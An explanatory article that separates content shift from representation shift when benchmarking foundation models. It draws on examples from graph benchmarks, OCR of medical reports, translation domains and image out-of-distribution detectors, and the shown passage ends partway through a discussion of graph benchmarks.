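# Separating semantic generalization from robustness to representation shift when benchmarking pre-trained foundation models

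## What are content shift and representation shift, and why measure them separately?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Examples include large language models such as GPT and Claude, as well as models for images, molecules and networks of linked records. Performance often drops when such a model receives data unlike its training data. The new data may cover an unfamiliar subject, which is a content shift, or present a familiar subject in an unfamiliar encoding, format or type of recording, which is a representation shift. A model that maintains its performance under content shift shows semantic generalization, and one that maintains it under representation shift is robust to that shift. If a model fails a test that changes both subject and encoding, the result may not show which change caused the failure.

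### How developers build foundation models and researchers score them

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because the trained model is unfinished and serves as a common base for many task-specific models. Pre-training, the first stage, usually needs no human labels. Developers hide part of the raw data and train the model to fill it in. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned this way by guessing missing words in sentences. Since the hidden part serves as the correct answer, pre-training can use far more material than people could label.

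The second stage is adaptation, in which developers fit the model to one task using little labelled data. They can freeze the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) and train only a small added component, called an adapter. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on the task's own examples so that its parameters change. Or they can leave the parameters alone and put a few worked examples into the prompt, the input that contains the question. Fine-tuning requires the most memory and full access to the model, whereas prompting requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Bommasani and colleagues report that lightweight methods, such as adapters, sometimes perform about as well as full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters.

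Many benchmarks test adaptation from a handful of examples, because labels are scarce in much of the work for which people want these models. In each K-shot episode, the model adapts to K labelled examples of each class, and researchers then test it on other items. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, putting a fifth of each dataset into a training pool and keeping the rest for testing. If a dataset has three classes and K is 1, an episode starts with three labelled examples from the pool, one per class. In the basic form of the procedure, a small adapter trains on those three examples while the pre-trained weights stay frozen, and the researchers then evaluate the model on the test set. Because a single example can represent its class poorly, they draw 50 episodes per dataset and run each with five random seeds, for a total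 of 250 runs per dataset.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is usually an average over the items, such as the percentage correct. It is easy to read too much into this average. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares benchmarks with psychological tests and finds that language-model researchers often assume the score measures performance on the task, whereas psychologists would first require evidence that it does. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), and according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of them had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites work in which models exploited the list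 of options in multiple-choice questions, so part of the score reflected the answer format.

Researchers use distributions to describe what is new in a test. A distribution is the population that examples come from, including how common each kind is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions (p_train ≠ p_test). A foundation model has two training distributions, one for pre-training and one for adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts poverty from satellite pictures. Developers might pre-train it on unlabelled pictures from the whole world, adapt it with labelled examples from Nigeria and test it in Malawi. Malawi is then new to the adaptation stage but not to pre-training, so it is incomplete to call test data new without saying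 which stage they are new to.

### One model, four kinds of notes

Suppose a model has learned to find deadlines in typed English medical notes, such as one in which a patient should return for a blood test by 14 March. A law office then gives the model typed notes, such as one in which a client must file a reply by 14 March. The subject is new, but the language, characters and file format are the same. If a hospital instead gives the model scanned medical notes, only the representation changes, because each note is now a grid of pixels instead of a string of characters. Scanned legal notes would change both the subject and the representation.

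| | Typed text | Scanned pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical notes** | Nothing new | Representation shift |
| **Legal notes** | Content shift | Both shifts |

The bottom right cell need not equal the sum of its neighbours. A model that handles medical text well can infer a smudged "haemoglobin" from the words around it, but it may not be able to infer a smudged "estoppel" in a legal note. The scan then reduces accuracy more on the legal note than on the medical one. The difference between the bottom right cell and the sum of its neighbours, whether positive or negative, is called the interaction, and detecting it requires results for all four cells.

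Real data seldom come so neatly sorted. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, studied 340 printed ultrasound reports from obstetric care in India that staff had photographed with their phones. The photographs had blur, shadows and text showing through from the back of the page. The reports also used phrases of Indian medical English, such as "liquor is adequate" for a normal amount of amniotic fluid, which a model raised on North American records may rarely have seen. If such a model did badly on these reports, the camera and the wording would both be suspects. (Whether regional wording belongs to content or to representation is itself open to argument.)

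### Why the cause of a failure matters

The two shifts call for different remedies. The obvious remedy for a content shift is to broaden the subjects covered in training, for example by adding more legal text to pre-training or by training further on legal text before adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues note that LegalBERT, a variant of BERT pre-trained only on legal documents, did better than the general BERT on legal tasks, which is evidence that this can work. They add that continued training of a general model sometimes does worse on legal documents than training from scratch, so diagnosing the shift correctly doesn't settle which remedy is best.

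That legal text would not help a model that cannot read a scan. A better encoder, the part of the model that turns raw input into internal numbers, might help, as might a better converter placed in front of the model. For scans, the converter is usually optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters. Its quality varies widely. On 60 of the ultrasound reports, Neveditsin and colleagues measured a word error rate of 27.6% for Tesseract, a classical OCR program, against 7.5% to 9.6% for three compact models that process both images and text. Tesseract reproduced only about 76% of the numbers correctly, compared with 93% to 95% for the three models. Replacing the converter would be an inexpensive and sensible first step for a hospital that scans its archive, but it would not help a law office with typed files.

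Changing the representation can lower a model's accuracy even when the content stays the same. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared typed questions with the same questions shown as images. Across 18 models, accuracy on knowledge questions without other pictures was on average 15.2 percentage points lower in the image version. These models had all learned to process images, so the gap measures their sensitivity to the encoding but does not show what happens when the encoding is wholly new.

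A gap of this kind does not show what would close it. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models identical questions as text and as images, and also had each model transcribe the image and then answer from its own transcript. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the open model InternVL3-8B scored 78.0% with text, 42.5% with images and 87.9% from its transcripts. Transcribing first made GPT-5.2 worse, lowering its score from 96.5% to 68.2%. Across all models and tasks, transcription errors correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.163). From more than 5,000 wrong answers, Sun and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that most models wrote far shorter answers when given an image and skipped the step-by-step working. Training two of the models on their own written reasoning, paired with the image version of each question, closed the gap. A team that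 saw only the low image scores could easily have spent its money on better character recognition instead.

Models sometimes do better with images than with text. On questions about scientific articles, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with pictures of the pages than with extracted text, GPT-5.2 by 25 points. They suggest that such pages resemble the documents in the models' pre-training data. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) also found that images outperformed OCR text on two document collections, though OCR errors may account for part of the difference. So whether an input format counts as a representation shift depends on the model's training data. A scanned page, for example, is a shift for a model trained on typed notes but not for one trained on PDFs.

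The second reason to separate the causes is to predict how a model will do in new settings. Suppose a developer finds that the model from the notes example does much worse on scanned legal notes than on typed medical notes. From that result alone, the developer can't tell how the model will do at a law office with typed files or at a hospital with a paper archive. The law office has little to worry about if the scans caused the drop, while the hospital has little to worry about if the legal content did. The cause also affects predictions about later performance, since a move to electronic filing would remove a problem with scans but not one with legal content.

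Hospitals already face this uncertainty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse in practice than Epic had claimed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts readmission with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. This small gap may hide a large one for some group of patients. The second hospital might record certain diseases differently, which would call for a change in how the data is processed. Its doctors might instead prescribe different drugs. That is a change in the medicine itself, and the model may need an update for the patients affected.

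Statistical methods exist for tracing such drops to a cause, but most of them make a different distinction. Cai and colleagues separate changes in the inputs (X) from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes (Y given X). Their example is a model that predicts employment, trained on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%. In Maryland, its accuracy was only 61%. The remedy depends on the cause. If Maryland simply has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, the developers can reweight the old data. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, the developers may need new labels or additional variables. If Maryland has groups that were rare in West Virginia, a survey of those groups would help. In the case of the notes, though, legal subject matter and scanned pages both change the inputs, so the method would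 group them together unless somebody first described the data in terms that tell them apart.

Another difficulty is that several causes can act at once. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) lists data quality, the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels as causes that may occur together, and divides the total change in performance among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Such an analysis starts from a failure and has to use whatever data the deployment produced. A benchmark builder can instead choose the test data in advance so that only the subject or only the encoding changes.

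### Graphs and graph neural networks

The most direct attempt to use that freedom concerns graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Nodes and edges can carry further data, such as the text of a paper's abstract. The usual tasks are to classify a node (such as a paper by its field), an edge (by the kind of relation it represents) or a whole graph (such as a molecule by whether it is active against HIV).

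A graph neural network (GNN) computes a description of each node from the node's neighbours. Suppose every paper in a citation graph starts with one number, the share of medical terms in its abstract. Paper A has 0.2, and its two neighbours have 0.8 and 0.6. The simplest network replaces A's number with the average of the three, about 0.53, and does the same for every other paper. After a second round, A's number also depends on papers two links away. Actual GNNs work on the same principle, but they use a long list of numbers for each node, and training determines how they combine the lists. The form of the graph matters so much because averaging is useful when linked nodes tend to be alike, but makes different nodes harder to tell apart when links tend to join them.

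Developers pre-train a graph foundation model (GFM) on many graphs and adapt it to new ones. Yu and colleagues tested eight GFMs on 33 datasets, which they sorted by topic domain and by format domain. Datasets in the same topic domain share subject matter, such as citations, online shopping or proteins. Datasets in the same format domain share a form of encoding. For example, a graph may have one or several types of node, and it may be fixed or record how its links change over time.

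The four cases in the notes example have counterparts in this collection. Cora is a citation graph with one type of node and attached text. For a model that has learned from graphs like Cora, the shopping graph Products is a content shift, because it has the same format but describes goods. DBLP is a representation shift, because it also covers citations but has several types of node and edge. Amazon, a shopping graph with several types, combines the two shifts. The match with the notes example is not exact, because DBLP and Amazon also lack text, so changing the format changes more than one property of the encoding.

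## Can content and representation really be told apart?

Content and representation can often be told apart for a single task, as long as somebody can identify how the encoding changed and check that the right answer can still be recovered from the new data. Sorting whole datasets this way is much harder, because what benchmark builders call a format may be an encoding, a gap in the data, or a fact about the labels.

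### A formal definition

Let z be the content of an item, g the encoding, and x = g(z) the data that the model receives. The correct answer, y, depends on z. In the notes example, z is the wording of the note, g is typing or scanning, and y is the deadline. A content shift changes only the distribution of z, and a representation shift changes only g.

Storkey (2009), in *When Training and Test Sets Are Different*, described representation shift in almost the same terms but called it "domain shift". One of his examples of content is a sum of yen, adjusted for inflation to a fixed date. Observers see only some function of this quantity, and the function can differ between training and test. The relation between the content and the answer stays the same, but the relation between the observed data and the answer may change. For example, suppose a model built to flag adults who weigh under 50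 kilograms is used at a clinic that records weight in pounds. A record of 100 there means about 45 kilograms, so the model should flag the patient, but it doesn't because it treats the record as 100 kilograms.

The equation alone does not determine what z is. The colour in a photograph of a tomato could be part of the content, since it shows how ripe the tomato is, or part of the encoding, since it depends on the camera and the light. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and Gresele, 2021) defines content as whatever deliberate alterations to the data leave unchanged, and style as whatever they may change. It proves that, under certain conditions, pairs of views of the same item are enough to recover the content, up to a reversible change of coordinates, even if content and style are correlated or one influences the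 other.

Whether a feature counts as content or style depends on which alterations the researcher picks. If they include changes of colour, colour counts as style, which suits a model that has to recognize tomatoes but harms one that has to judge their ripeness. The boundary between content and representation therefore depends on the task, and writing style is content for a model that identifies the author of a text.

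### When a new encoding loses information

Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit loses nothing, because anyone can convert it back. An encoding preserves all the content if different contents always produce different data. A particular task requires only that contents with different correct answers produce different data. Rounding temperatures to the nearest degree fails this requirement if a model must report fevers above 38.0 degrees, because 37.6 and 38.4 both become 38. Rounding is harmless if the task is to spot broken thermometers that read 20.

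In information theory, the condition is I(X; Y) = I(Z; Y). The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing the data reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(Z; Y) is the same quantity for the content. Re-encoding the content can make I(X; Y) smaller than I(Z; Y) but never larger. If the two are equal, any drop in accuracy is due to the model, since a better model could in principle do as well as before. If I(X; Y) is smaller, some of the drop may be unavoidable, and counting all of it against the model's robustness would be unfair. For example, a clean image of a typed question keeps every word, but a blurred photograph of an ultrasound report may not.

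Even when two representations contain the same information, the answer can be harder to find in one than in the other. Anyone with the key can reverse encryption, for example, but a language model would fail to find deadlines in encrypted notes.

### Rival names for the shifts

Most of the literature on changing data doesn't use z and, like Cai and colleagues, describes shifts by how they affect probabilities. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of the inputs, P(x), while concept shift changes how the inputs relate to the labels, P(y | x). Prior probability shift changes how common each class is, as when the share of spam in a mailbox goes up.

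Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed standard versions of these definitions because they had found the usage in disarray. They counted six other names for dataset shift as a whole, and definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another. Most of these required P(y | x) to stay the same, but one required it to change. (The odd one out came from an earlier paper by a member of their own team.)

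None of the three terms matches representation shift. Switching from kilograms to pounds changes both P(x) and P(y | x), a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside as rare and, for now, impossible to solve. Yet anyone who knows the units can solve it by multiplication. Switching body temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, however, is an ordinary covariate shift. No living patient has a temperature of 100 degrees Celsius, so readings on the two scales never overlap and a single rule can handle both. A switch of units is therefore classified differently depending on whether the old and new numbers overlap.

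"Semantic shift" usually means something narrower than content shift. In out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag unfamiliar inputs, it refers to classes that were absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) uses the term this way and counts new backgrounds and sensors as covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) also describes semantic shift in terms of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, but formally defines it as a change in P(y | x). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi et al., 2026) defines it as a change in P(y).

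These definitions are not equivalent. If flu becomes twice as common in winter, P(y) changes, and if doctors lower the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, P(y | x) changes, but neither change adds a new class. Moving from medical to legal notes shifts the content but need not add new classes either, because the task is still to find deadlines.

The aims differ too. Gabetni and colleagues want a model to raise an alert when it encounters a semantic shift instead of generalizing, whereas a benchmark of semantic generalization rewards a model for continuing to perform well on the new subject. A good score in one literature is therefore no evidence of a good score in the other.

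| Term | What changes | In terms of z and g |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not their relation to the labels | Content shift, representation shift or both |
| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and labels | Usually neither, because the labelling rule changes |
| Prior probability shift | How common each class is | Content shift |
| Domain shift, as Storkey uses it | The encoding | Representation shift |
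| Semantic shift | New classes, P(y \| x) or P(y), depending on the author | Content shift, if it means new classes |

Software also has trouble telling the shifts apart. Jaziri and colleagues tested existing detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The detectors were good at flagging unfamiliar images, but they gave heavily overlapping scores to altered versions of familiar images and to pictures of new things, such as butterflies. Jaziri and colleagues partly explain this with a proof that when a detector reduces each input to one number, and different inputs can share a number, some different shifts produce exactly the same scores. Their own method can often tell which kind of shift has occurred by taking several measurements while an image generator reconstructs the input from increasing amounts of noise.

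### Topic and genre in machine translation

Translation researchers faced this problem long before graph foundation models existed. They adapted their systems to new "domains", which mostly meant texts from a different source, and these texts usually differed in both subject and style. *What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) divides domain into topic, the general subject of a text, and genre, which covers its function, style and type.

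To measure the two separately, they collected Arabic news articles and readers' comments on them, plus English translations of both. Each article and its comments share a topic, so the topics are balanced across the two genres. They also trained their translation system on equal amounts of news and user-written text. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

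| Topic | News | Comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Economy | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Health | 19.3 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Politics | 21.3 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Security | 19.3 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| All topics | 19.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

Van der Wees and colleagues emphasize that genre mattered far more than topic. The gap between genres was 3.9 points, while topics differed by only 0.6 points on average. That is true of the averages, but the effect of topic depended strongly on genre. Politics was the easiest topic in the news and the hardest in the comments, so its average looks unremarkable.

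The study also offers a likely reason. A bilingual annotator classified the system's out-of-vocabulary words in 500 sentences. Dialect forms made up 25% of these words in political texts and at most 10.5% in any other topic, because some of the articles were about elections in Egypt and commenters wrote in Egyptian Arabic. The topic had influenced the form of the writing, and balancing the dataset could not prevent that.

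Separating the axes did help in choosing a remedy. Spelling errors accounted for 42.6% of the unknown words in comments, compared with 5.6% in news, so Van der Wees and colleagues suggest normalizing the text before translation, which addresses representation.

### Topic and format on the web

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as a precedent for its own two axes, topic and format. Topic means subject matter, and format means style, intent and venue. Its system, WebOrganizer, describes what is in the large collections of web pages used to train language models by giving each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or user review. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and two small classifiers trained on its labels then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of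 words).

They then measured how much the two labels overlap, using normalized mutual information:

NMI(T; F) = 2 I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the uncertainty about the topic of a random page, H(F) is the uncertainty about its format, and I(T; F) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The normalized mutual information computed from these quantities is 0 if the topic reveals nothing about the format and 1 if each determines the other. Wettig and colleagues obtained about 0.10 and concluded that treating the two as independent is a good approximation.

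A value of 0.10 is low, but it isn't nothing. Imagine a corpus with two equally common topics and two equally common formats. At 0.10, somebody who knew the topic of a page could guess its format correctly about 68% of the time, instead of 50%. On the real web the dependence is concentrated in certain pairs. To find them, Wettig and colleagues computed a score for each topic t and format f:

NPMI(t; f) = log [p(t, f) / (p(t) p(f))] / log [1 / p(t, f)]

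This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. Most pairs score close to 0, with understandable exceptions such as software development and documentation.

Some of the separation is built into the labels. Under the labelling instructions, the model had to judge topic separately from format, so a research paper about legal issues would not count as a legal notice. It also had to give each page exactly one topic and one format, even if several fitted, and its confidence was below 75% for about a fifth of the format labels. The 0.10 therefore shows that people can design two sets of labels that barely overlap on the web, but not that web pages naturally vary along two independent dimensions.

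Automatic clustering matched topic much better than format. Wettig and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which places texts on similar matters close together, and then sorted the pages into 24 clusters with a standard algorithm. The clusters had a normalized mutual information of about 0.46 with topic and only 0.13 with format. Using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03. Another embedding model might do better, but a benchmark builder who relied on clusters like these for variety would get a range of topics and might miss most of the formats.

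Wettig and colleagues also used the independence assumption to choose training data. They estimated the best mixture of topics and the best mixture of formats, multiplied the two proportions for every topic-format pair, and trained language models with a billion parameters on the results, although the corpus did not contain enough pages for some pairs. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% without any reweighting, 53.7% with the topic mixture, 53.4% with the format mixture and 54.6% with both. Both topic and format evidently matter. If their gains had added up, the combination would have reached 55.5%. The shortfall is small and may be noise, but the gains need not add up, because two labels that are almost independent in a corpus can still interact in their effects on a model.

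### Three kinds of graph format

Yu and colleagues took their topic and format domains from WebOrganizer. A web page's format is always a way of presenting text, but the properties they call graph formats have less in common.

Node types come closest to being purely a choice of encoding. A citation graph might mark some nodes as papers and others as authors, or it might store all nodes as the same kind of object and write "paper" or "author" in a text field. Yu and colleagues convert the first format to the second for models that accept only one kind of node. The conversion loses nothing if the model reads the text field, but a model that ignores text may never receive the types.

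Text and time are different because removing them from a graph removes information. For models that cannot handle change over time, Yu and colleagues keep only the final state of a graph. One user may have formed their links over ten years and another may have formed the same links in one afternoon, but the final state doesn't show this difference. Likewise, removing the abstracts from a citation graph changes more than its notation, since no converter could restore them. A model may do worse on such graphs because the answer is no longer in the data.

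Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, is the hardest property to classify as content or representation. It is usually measured as the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class, and a graph with a low fraction is called heterophilic. The fraction is 0.81 for the citation graph Cora and 0.12 for Texas, a small graph of web pages. Homophily strongly affects graph neural networks because they average over neighbours, which is a practical reason to include it in a benchmark.

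It is arguably not a matter of representation, however. If the people in a friendship network are labeled by age group, the ratio will be high, because friends tend to be close in age. If the same people are labeled by month of birth, the ratio will fall to roughly what chance would produce. The people, links and file format stay the same, so neither z nor g has changed. Only the relation between the content and the labels has changed, which makes this closer to a concept shift. The ratio also depends on what someone chose to count as a link. Linking people by workplace instead of friendship would change the ratio without changing the labels, but it would also replace one set of facts about these people with another, which goes well beyond re-encoding.

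Homophily also raises a difficulty for pre-training, because computing the homophily ratio requires labels and the models in this benchmark pre-train on unlabelled graphs. Yu and colleagues still include homophily in the definition of their base format, the plain graphs from which they measure transfer to other formats. They list no ratio for three of the six datasets that represent this format (COX2, PROTEINS and ENZYMES), where the labels belong to whole graphs rather than to nodes.

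A dataset can also have several formats at once. The citation graph ogbn-mag has several node types and a low homophily ratio of 0.30. Texas combines low homophily with text. Actor also has text, and Yu and colleagues use it to test transfer to heterophilic graphs, although its homophily ratio of 0.56 means that most of its links join nodes of the same class. Graph format is therefore better described as a list of separate properties than as one variable with six values. When a model does badly on ogbn-mag, attributing the result to format leaves unclear whether the node types or the low homophily caused it.

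### Should a benchmark treat the two as independent?

Yu and colleagues describe topic and format as "largely orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. They point out that Cora and DBLP share a topic but not a format, while Actor and the molecular dataset HIV both have a single node type but differ in topic. The claim is convincing as a statement about what is possible, and it can hold even if topic and format are correlated in the world. Comments and news articles normally cover different mixtures of topics, but Van der Wees and colleagues made the mixtures equal by choosing which texts to include. Doctors running a drug trial similarly balance patients' ages across groups, although age and medication are correlated in ordinary life.

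The objection is that a benchmark has to use existing datasets. In the collection of 33 graph datasets, all four relational graphs, in which links stand for different kinds of relation, are about common-sense knowledge, and they are the only common-sense graphs. Both graphs that change over time come from the social and web domain. Nobody can use this collection to separate the effects of relational links and common-sense content, however distinct the two ideas may be. Even a perfectly balanced collection would not make the effects additive, as the political comments show.

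Orthogonality is thus a reasonable design goal for a benchmark, but naming content and representation separately does not guarantee it. The claim of orthogonality is strongest when the test encodes the same items in two ways and both versions contain what the model needs for the task. It is weaker for Cora and DBLP, which are different collections of papers, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from the papers as easily as from the node types. To isolate the effect of the node types, a researcher would have to encode DBLP with and without them and keep the papers, links and labels the same.

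## What goes wrong when a benchmark varies only one of them?

A benchmark meant to vary only the subject must still present its data in some format. Its builders can use one format throughout, or they can use existing datasets without recording their formats. In both cases, readers can easily attribute a model's score to the wrong cause. Benchmarks that vary only the format have the same problem with their subjects.

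### How the scores mislead

Suppose every item in a benchmark is typed, while the subjects range from tax law to veterinary medicine. A model that learned mostly from typed text will probably outscore one that learned mostly from scans, and readers may conclude that it generalizes better to new subjects. But its advantage could come entirely from pre-training on the format the benchmark uses. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier graph benchmarks. A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy each model loses between familiar and new subjects in the same format. If both lose five points, neither has shown better semantic generalization, even if one scores much higher.

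Readers can also mistake a format failure for a content failure. The model that learned from scans would do badly on tax law and veterinary medicine, and its developers might add those subjects to its training when it needed practice with typed text instead.

Sometimes neither shift is to blame, because the new material is harder for any model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, imagine a model that scores 90 on the domain it trained on and 75 on a new one. Most studies report the 15-point difference, which they call the source drop. Calderon and colleagues also ask what the model would have scored if it had trained on the new domain, and they call the shortfall from that score the target drop. The two are related as follows:

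source drop = target drop + (score when trained and tested on the old domain − score when trained and tested on the new domain)

If a model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on a new one, its source drop is 15 points. If training on the new domain would have produced a score of 80 there, the target drop is 5 points and the other 10 reflect harder material. If it would have produced only 70, the shift did no harm. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts in seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the source drop in five of the tasks. Some of this is true by definition, since the source drop includes that difference. The target drop corrects for difficulty but does not separate content from representation. The domains in the study include fiction and telephone conversations,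 which differ in both subject and style.

An average over mixed data can hide opposite weaknesses. In an invented example, two models that find deadlines both score 92% on typed medical notes. A benchmark then tests them on legal notes to measure how well they handle a new subject. Half of the legal notes happen to be scans, but the benchmark doesn't record which.

| Accuracy (%), invented numbers | Model A | Model B |
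|---|---|---|
| Typed medical notes | 92 | 92 |
| Typed legal notes | 90 | 72 |
| Scanned medical notes | 52 | 88 |
| Scanned legal notes | 50 | 68 |
| **Benchmark score (all legal notes)** | **70** | **70** |

The models tie on the benchmark, and both appear to lose 22 points because of the new subject. Testing the axes separately shows that Model A loses only 2 points from legal content but 40 from scanning, while Model B loses 20 from legal content and 4 from scanning. Model A is therefore the better choice for a law office with typed files, and Model B for a hospital with a paper archive.

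The tie also depends on the share of scans, which nobody chose. If a quarter of the legal notes were scans, Model A would win by 80 to 71. If three quarters were, Model B would win by 69 to 60.

### Image detectors that responded to style

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection made this kind of mistake with images. Their detectors score each image for familiarity and flag those that score low. Many detectors were meant to flag new classes, which are kinds of object that an image classifier had not learned. The known classes usually came from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the new ones often came from other collections. Those collections could differ from ImageNet in the type of photograph as well as the objects, so a detector could succeed by responding to either difference.

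*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set that changes the classes but keeps the type of photograph nearly the same. Its 31,807 images cover 637 classes and all come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. Most of the work went into making sure that the new classes were new. Yang and colleagues removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream, which is an ImageNet-1K class. They removed all living things because the hierarchy of terms behind ImageNet is incomplete and doesn't, for instance, list cattle as herbivores. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to avoid pairs that people confuse in photographs, such as violins and violas.

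They tested nine detectors on 13 image classifiers. The baseline, which is the simplest detector, uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The AUROC scores below give the percent chance that a detector rates a random image of a known class as more familiar than a random image of a new class. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50. OpenImage-O is an earlier set of images from new classes, taken from a different source.

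| Detector | Known classes vs OpenImage-O | Known classes vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |

ASH-B beat the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer detectors beat the baseline by even one point. In the last column, the known classes appear as sketches and the new ones as photographs. A detector of new classes should rate the sketches as more familiar, but all nine scored below 50, which means they more often rated the photograph of a new class as more familiar. The newer detectors did this more often than the baseline.

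The shrinking gains do not prove by themselves that style was responsible. The baseline also did worse on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O, so the new classes in ImageNet-OOD may just be harder to tell from the known ones. Yang and colleagues got more direct evidence by running detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. The detectors scored near chance on ImageNet-OOD, as expected for networks that had not learned any classes. But they flagged blurred pictures as new and rated noisy pictures as familiar, so part of their response to style did not depend on what a network had learned.

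Yang and colleagues also give the example of a photograph of an ostrich. Zooming in on the bird left the classifier 98% confident in the right answer, but ViM, which had rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then rated it as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

Responding to style can be useful when the goal is to warn of likely classifier errors, since a sketch that the classifier mislabels should then be flagged. The baseline was better at this task too, scoring 86.9 on ImageNet-OOD against 84.1 for Max-Logit. The newer detectors' apparent progress therefore depended heavily on the choice of test data.

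### Known and new classes in the same styles

ImageNet-OOD holds style nearly constant, so it can't show how a change of style affects the detection of new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) provides a matched pair of tests. The first, ImageNet-X, splits the classes of ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 new ones, deliberately putting closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians are a known class and Great Pyrenees dogs are a new one.

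The second test, ImageNet-FS-X, applies the same division to three variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, artworks and other renditions, and artificially corrupted images. Earlier tests had added such variants only to the known classes. In ImageNet-FS-X, both known and new classes appear in every style, so an unusual style doesn't indicate that the class is new. Comparing a detector's scores on the two tests shows how much the added styles harm its ability to recognize new classes.

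Noda and colleagues tested nine detection methods based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. All nine scored lower on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by between 3.7 and 7.3 AUROC points. Two of them, CLIPN-A and EOE, show a real but less extreme case of the tie in the invented example. They scored 77.08 and 77.07 on ImageNet-X, but 69.81 and 71.76 on ImageNet-FS-X, where the styles varied.

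Noda and colleagues also conclude that methods adapted with a few labelled images lost more than methods used without adaptation, because they had overfitted to the style of those images. The evidence is thin, since the average losses were 5.9 points with adaptation and 5.3 without, and the method with the largest loss, CLIPN-A, was not adapted this way. Noda and colleagues also report a single score for all the styles in ImageNet-FS-X, which could hide that a method handles artworks well and corrupted images badly.

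### Graph benchmarks that fixed the format or the field

Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2025) say that popular benchmarks for predicting properties of nodes in graphs cover few kinds of data, and that researchers often evaluate graph neural networks on just a few citation networks. *GraphLand* adds 14 industrial datasets with tables of mixed features, a type of data they say is left out by the usual focus on text-attributed graphs.

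Chen, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Text-space Graph Foundation Models*, used graphs from different fields but kept the input format the same. They assembled more than 20 datasets, including citation, shopping and molecular graphs. They expressed every node's attributes as text, then used a language model to turn the text into vectors.

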